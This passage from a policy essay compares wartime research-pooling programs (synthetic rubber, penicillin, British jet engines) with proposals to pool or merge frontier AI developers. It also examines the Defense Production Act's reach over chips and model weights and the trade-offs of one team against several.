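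A company that joins gets a defence against antitrust claims over what it does to develop or carry out the agreement. Unlike the 1942 certificate, the defence doesn't stop anyone from suing, and the company has to prove that it followed the rules and the agreement's terms. The defence also fails if the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. It could still remove much of the risk from exchanging safety research, and perhaps from agreeing on pace. The statute doesn't obviously prevent companies from sharing know-how under such an agreement, if the government approves the plan and the companies are willing.

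In August 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to set up an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. It let competing manufacturers and distributors discuss shortages and coordinate deliveries of items such as masks and drugs. These were known products, and the agency did not ask drug companies to pool their research, so the agreement is weak evidence that the same method would get AI developers to reveal how they train their models.

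The compulsory powers might help a government obtain the companies' chips. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Act, read literally, would let the president control the distribution of computing resources so completely that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. This would amount to a monopoly without formal nationalization. She adds that lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as a way to give government orders priority.

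The Defense Production Act's conditions fit chips fairly well. Before controlling how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that meeting the government's needs in another way would cause serious disruption and hardship. Advanced chips have often been scarce. The government could therefore demand priority on chips for its own data center with more confidence than it could order every other company to stop training models, as the president does in *AI 2027*.

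The Act does not clearly permit the government to make a developer hand over its model's weights. A developer can copy its weights endlessly, so they are hard to describe as scarce. The Act's definition of "materials" covers technical information only when it goes with the use of a physical material or product. The government might order a company to run its model for the military before serving other customers. Ordering it to deliver the model itself would be harder, since the regulations on priority orders let a company refuse to supply something it doesn't normally provide, and most frontier developers sell the use of their best models without releasing the weights.

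The original Act gave the president a more direct power, to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government could still try to take a company's property under other laws and pay compensation, or Congress could pass a new law. The older patent statutes would help little, because developers protect their weights and training methods mainly as trade secrets.

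The law gives the government even less power over where people work. The power to impose contracts excludes contracts of employment, so the president cannot use it to assign an OpenAI researcher to Google. The Act lets the government organize a reserve of business executives who could serve in an emergency, but only as volunteers.

### The Act's future and events in 2026

Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap funding law at the beginning of September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the programs it extended. The compulsory powers therefore remained in force through the autumn. At the end of October, The Legal 500's *Beyond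 The Midterms* (2026) forecast that Congress would return after the elections and choose between longer-term legislation and another temporary extension for the laws and programs expiring on 11 December.

Most of the Defense Production Act lapsed in October and November 2025, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the section on voluntary agreements among the few that do not expire. In another lapse, companies could keep their antitrust defence for these agreements even if the president temporarily lost the power to put government orders first.

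A House bill would renew the rest of the Act until 2031 but let the president use the priority power only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. A president who wanted chips for an AI project would first have to declare an emergency, which may not be a high barrier but would make the decision more public.

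The US government had taken several steps on AI by October 2026, but none pooled the companies' research. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it was voluntary and covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. An official in that post might organize a joint program, but the appointment alone did not give him any company's model weights or know-how. The developers were still training and selling competing models. The merger Aschenbrenner forecast had not begun, although his forecast allowed until 2028.

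Weapons makers had come closer to the wartime procedure. In June 2026, Trump authorized voluntary agreements to increase munitions production during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Michael Cadenazzi, the defense official in charge of industrial policy, wanted competing companies to work together on "nasty issues in the supply chain". The move allowed cooperation that the government might otherwise consider anticompetitive, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. The move took about nine months to prepare, even though the companies were regular defense contractors and the government was their main customer. An agreement among AI developers, which have much larger civilian businesses to protect, could easily take longer.

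## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far they apply to AI

None of the four wartime programs merged the leading companies in its field. Otherwise they differed a good deal, as the table shows.

| | Synthetic rubber | Penicillin from mold | Synthetic penicillin | British jet engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone know it could be done? | Yes. German factories already made Buna S | Only in small amounts | No | Yes. Whittle's early engines ran, though unreliably |
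| What did companies share? | Patents and some know-how, mostly within small groups | Mold strains, clinical results and some production methods | Monthly research reports, with licences if OSRD required them | Designs and test data |
| Who paid? | The government | Companies, for nearly three quarters of plant costs; the government bought the drug | Apparently the companies | Mostly the government |
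| Did teams stay separate? | Yes | Yes | Yes | The manufacturers did; the state merged Power Jets with its own researchers |
| What did the leading firm get? | Standard gave up Buna S royalties but kept its butyl patents and bought butyl plants | Merck and Pfizer kept their plants, and Merck later sold know-how abroad | Merck was due free licences to all relevant patents, but there was no usable process | Power Jets got a buyout of £135,563; Rolls-Royce got Rover's jet factory |
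| How did sharing end? | The exchanges closed between 1946 and 1952 | Government allocation stopped in 1945, and companies turned to drugs they could patent | The exchange closed in October 1945 | Manufacturers threatened to leave if Power Jets competed with them; it became a state laboratory in 1946 |

Synthetic penicillin was the only program that began without a working method, and the only one that never delivered its product. It failed despite having the fullest system of reporting, so regular reports could not make up for a missing discovery. Gross and Sampat list poor exchange between the British and American groups among the causes of the failure, which suggests the reports left out a good deal. But John Sheehan needed nine years to synthesize penicillin even after chemists had settled its structure, so better reports would probably not have been enough.

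Public money was not essential to sharing. The government owned the rubber plants and companies paid for most of the penicillin plants, yet both rubber and mold-grown penicillin reached mass production. The companies trying to synthesize penicillin seem to have paid for their own research. Gross and Sampat describe these companies' contracts as token agreements without funding, meant mainly to promote the sharing of information and licences. Their account fits the published contract better than the claim that OSRD's medical committee funded the work. Ownership mattered more later, because a penicillin producer could keep the profit from a better process, while a rubber operator on a fixed fee could not, which was Solo's main complaint.

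Leading firms benefited from sharing if they also had factories and large engineering staffs. Power Jets had little except its designs, so it had almost nothing left to bargain with once its rivals had seen them. Other companies were wary of sharing from the start. According to Sampat, when Vannevar Bush met Merck, Pfizer, Lederle and Squibb in October 1941, three would not commit to sharing information. Merck was willing but worried about the antitrust laws, and in December it agreed to share if the Justice Department allowed it. The other three would only send periodic reports to OSRD's medical committee and let it decide what to pass on, so they were more willing to trust a public body than one another.

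The four cases don't show how a merger of rivals would have worked. Wilfrid Freeman wanted Rolls-Royce to absorb Power Jets, but the two companies could not agree on a price. Officials who could allocate steel and suspend the antitrust laws still left most competitors separate. They may have thought this was better for research, or just found it easier.

The cases are also weak evidence about long periods of peace. The butadiene agreement lasted ten years, but the government owned the plants throughout.

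### What the statistics measure

Gross and Sampat (2023) also studied the long-run effects of OSRD's research statistically, in *America, Jump-Started*. They collected the records of more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, and the resulting patents. They sorted American patents into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and calculated the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that OSRD had funded. They then compared clusters before and after the war.

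Funded and unfunded clusters had followed similar trends until the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded ones were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those with no OSRD funding. Doubling OSRD's share of a cluster's patents was associated with about 20 percent more patenting in 1960 and 30 percent more in 1970. The most dramatic case was Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where MIT ran OSRD's radar laboratory. The county's electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back briefly, and by 1960 were ten times their prewar level.

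Gross and Sampat think the growth came from new companies and inventors gathering where the research had been done and learning from one another. Later government funding and further patents by the wartime contractors do not seem to explain it. American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies also rose over 50 percent more than patenting in Britain and France, so research did not just move from one American county to another.

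However, these figures measure research funding, not pooling. A county where one company worked alone in secret counts the same as one where five rivals compared results every week, if OSRD funded the same share of each county's patents. The data also barely cover the four programs in the table. Rubber Reserve, not OSRD, ran the rubber program, and the jet engines were British. Medical research received less than 5 percent of OSRD's budget, according to *Crisis Innovation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Sampat counts only 81 patents from OSRD's medical contracts, compared with nearly 2,500 publications, because medical researchers seldom patented their work.

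For medicine, Gross and Sampat's *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* looked at scientific research instead, and found that the medical program had mixed results during the war but that the fields it supported grew quickly afterwards, especially in new subjects. Decades later, the increase was still about 60 percent for new subjects and just under 20 percent for existing ones, according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*. This study, too, compares fields by the research contracts they received, so it can't separate the value of exchanging results from the value of the money.

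Gross and Sampat do suggest that cooperation contributed. The radar laboratory brought academic scientists, manufacturers and military users together, and many of those relationships continued after the war. This is plausible, but they offer it as an interpretation. They also doubt that their results apply directly to today's research system, which is larger and more international, and where knowledge may spread more easily.

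Gross and Sampat are similarly careful about using OSRD as a model for other emergencies. They think its choices suit problems where the government is the final buyer, controls how people use the product, and can say clearly what it needs. OSRD also had advantages that a later program might lack. It started before the United States entered the war, it could draw on decades of basic science, and the research community was small enough for Bush and his friends to know most of the best people. Much of the evidence comes from the officials who ran the programs, and without a comparable country that did things differently, nobody can say which features were essential.

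### Four teams or one

Merging research teams can reduce the chance of success even if it produces a stronger team. Suppose four teams each have an independent 30 percent chance of solving a problem, meaning that one team's failure doesn't make the others any more likely to fail. The chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 percent, so at least one succeeds 76 percent of the time. If the four merge into one team with a 50 percent chance, the new team is better than any of the old ones, but the overall chance of success falls from 76 to 50 percent.

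Now suppose the teams stay separate but share their results, and that sharing raises each team's chance to 40 percent. The chance that all of them fail drops to 13 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent.

The second result depends on the teams' chances staying independent after they start sharing, which is unlikely. Researchers who read one another's reports may all take up the same promising idea and fail for the same reason. If there is a 23 percent chance that the four teams succeed or fail together, the overall chance of success falls back to about 76 percent, the same as without sharing. The teams would still do better than the merged one unless the chance of their succeeding or failing together reached about 79 percent. Even before sharing, separate teams are never fully independent. They hire people with similar training and read the same journals, as the penicillin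 chemists did when they trusted published reports that the molecule contained no sulfur. AI developers already train their models in broadly similar ways, so the figure for four of them without sharing would probably be below 76 percent.

The calculation also assumes enough money for four teams. If the teams had to divide a fixed supply of chips, each might have much less than a 30 percent chance of succeeding alone.

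In May 1942 OSRD was supporting five ways of making material for an atomic bomb. The scientists in charge proposed pilot plants for all five before they knew which would work, and the program dropped two of them the following year. Gross and Sampat consider such spending worthwhile in an emergency, even if much of it is wasted. But a second approach can discourage investment in the first, as the prospect of synthetic penicillin allegedly did with fermentation plants.

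The search for malaria drugs combined separate teams with a central record of their work. OSRD's medical committee supported the testing of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Its staff catalogued compounds from over 100 companies and institutions, and a company could submit a compound in confidence if it had a commercial interest in it. Officials could then spot gaps and avoid duplicate tests without showing every company's chemistry to its competitors. They argued throughout about how much to keep confidential, with William Mansfield Clark, who led the program, wanting to protect the companies and Bush wanting them to disclose more. In the end the army relied on atabrine, a German drug already on the market, once researchers had shown it was safe enough. Chloroquine, the best new drug, came too late for the war.

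Radar is the best wartime argument for putting researchers under one director. OSRD concentrated most of the work in the laboratory at MIT, which grew to nearly 4,000 people, and rejected a proposal to divide it among several universities. The parts of a radar set have to work together, and physicists already understood the basic principles, so there was less to gain from trying several unrelated approaches. But the laboratory was a new organization staffed largely by academics. Bell Labs, General Electric, RCA and the other companies that worked with it remained separate, so the laboratory's success does not show that a government could merge commercial rivals.

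AI research resembles both radar and the malaria search. Training a large model is a single engineering project in which chips, data and software have to fit together, which favors concentrating the work. But nobody knows which method will make very capable models reliably follow human intentions, and that is a reason to keep several groups working on the problem, whether in separate companies or within one project.

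### How AI development differs from the wartime programs

Wartime officials could measure their goals in tons of rubber or units of penicillin, and could reject projects that would take too long to help in the war. Bush preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. AI developers have no comparable endpoint. They don't agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence, and a company that reached it would presumably go on to train a better model.

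An open-ended goal makes sharing harder to accept, because a company can't tell how long it will have to share its secrets. Gross and Sampat suggest that governments can win support for crisis programs partly because the programs are temporary. Some narrower AI problems are more like the wartime ones. For example, developers could cooperate on protecting model weights from a particular kind of thief, or on testing whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus. A company could join a pool for one of these tasks and leave when the work was finished.

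Another difference is how quickly a rival could use what it received. OSRD at first expected the radar laboratory to hand over working models for manufacturers to copy, but copying was not enough. Companies had to send engineers to MIT to learn about each device, and the laboratory's researchers often followed it into the factory. A company that shared know-how during the war would usually stay ahead while its rivals learned.

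A developer that shared its model weights would have no such protection, because a competitor with enough chips could run the model almost immediately. The closest wartime parallel is a mold strain, which a company could also use without understanding it. But the best strain came from a public laboratory, whereas an AI developer would be giving away its main product and could not take the copy back. It would keep only its head start in knowing how to train the next model.

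The government's leverage over the rubber companies came from owning the plants. Frontier AI runs mostly on private investment, and the sums are far larger. In 2024 Belfield thought that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, on tens of millions of chips drawing five gigawatts of power. He expected this to cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. The wartime penicillin plants cost $30 million, and the synthetic rubber program cost about $700 million to build. Even allowing for inflation, buying similar control over AI would be very expensive for a government.

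Penicillin is a better guide here than rubber, because most producers owned their plants but still depended on the War Production Board for building materials. Belfield would use access to advanced chips in much the same way, as a reward for companies and countries that accept the rules. This could work on developers that always need the newest chips, but one with a large stock could refuse the rules for some time.

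Governments also bought most of what the wartime companies made, so a company that shared a secret did not have to worry about losing customers until after the war, if at all. AI developers compete for customers every day. Gross and Sampat contrast OSRD's research, which served military users, with climate research, which has to suit many kinds of private users who make their own decisions. AI is closer to climate research in this respect. A large government order could compensate developers for some lost business, but only a very large one could replace their civilian sales.

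Finally, the wartime pools could leave out their main foreign rivals. Germany was the enemy, so American and British companies had a reason unrelated to profit to help each other, and they did not need German consent. The Allies exchanged some of their most valuable secrets. In the autumn of 1940, for example, a British mission gave the United States the cavity magnetron, a microwave generator that the American radar program depended on.

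An American AI program could leave Chinese developers out too, if its aim was to stay ahead of them. It would be in a much weaker position if the aim was to slow everyone down, because the outsiders could keep going. Research ability is also more widely spread around the world than in the 1940s. Belfield answers that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The United States and its allies might therefore be able to restrain countries outside the program. But this assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous numbers of chips, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken the case for his plan.

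### Speed or time for safety

The wartime governments brought companies together to get more rubber, penicillin and engines, sooner. Some supporters of a single AI project want it for a similar reason, to reach superintelligence before China does. Others hope it would give developers more time for safety work, because a company that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor, while a single project would have no domestic competitor. No program in the table tried to delay its product, so the wartime record is much better evidence about speeding up development than about gaining time for safety.

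The aim also affects whether four teams are better than one. When the aim is a new drug, only one team has to succeed, and the failures cost only money. But if a technology could harm everyone, one failure may be enough to do so. Suppose that each of four AI developers independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 19 percent. If they share safety findings and each cuts its risk to 3 percent, the combined risk is still about 11 percent. A single project would be safer if its own risk were lower than that. These numbers are made up, and a single project's risk could be higher or lower than 5 percent. It would be under less commercial pressure, but fewer outsiders would understand the technology well enough to notice its mistakes.

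A skeptic could say that the wartime cases are almost useless as evidence that AI companies could cooperate to slow down, because the incentives are reversed. Companies in a pool meant to increase output benefit from using what the others contribute. Under an agreement to wait, each company would benefit most by secretly carrying on while the others kept their word. The closest equivalent in the 1940s was a cartel that restricted production, which Thurman Arnold would have taken to court.

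Wartime urgency also made people less careful. Gross and Sampat note that OSRD's medical program sometimes tested treatments on prisoners and people in institutions, in ways that would not be allowed today. The atomic program is a more worrying precedent. Its scientists pressed ahead because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but they tested their own in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan gave the government a reason to continue. Still, a project set up to win a race can acquire staff, money and political support that keep it going after the original rival has dropped out. The leaders of an AI project who promised to use their lead for safety might find it hard to stop for the same reason.

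Penicillin testing is a better precedent for people who want more time for safety. While the drug was scarce, rival producers supplied it for clinical trials and let OSRD's medical committee organize all of them. The producers could keep their manufacturing methods secret and still rely on one set of trials to show how well the drug worked. AI developers could do something similar with tests for dangerous abilities, but they would have less reason to accept the results. Good trial results helped every penicillin producer, while an AI company whose model failed a common test might have to delay the model as its competitors went ahead.

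Cheating on a slowdown might also be easier to detect than withholding know-how from a wartime pool. A very large training run needs a data center that draws as much power as a city, and Belfield suggests that auditors could check how such centers use their chips. So a government could have more success limiting large training runs than Rubber Reserve had getting companies to disclose their methods. But inspectors would be less likely to catch a company that improved its algorithms on a small number of chips.

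People who want faster progress and people who want more time could both support pooling safety research, because the sooner developers learn to control their models, the less delay they need later. Safety research is also the part of AI development that looks most like the wartime research, since the government could set particular problems and pay several teams to work on them. But safety findings can have commercial value. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company that discovered one would have the same reason to keep it secret as the tire makers had to protect their recipes.
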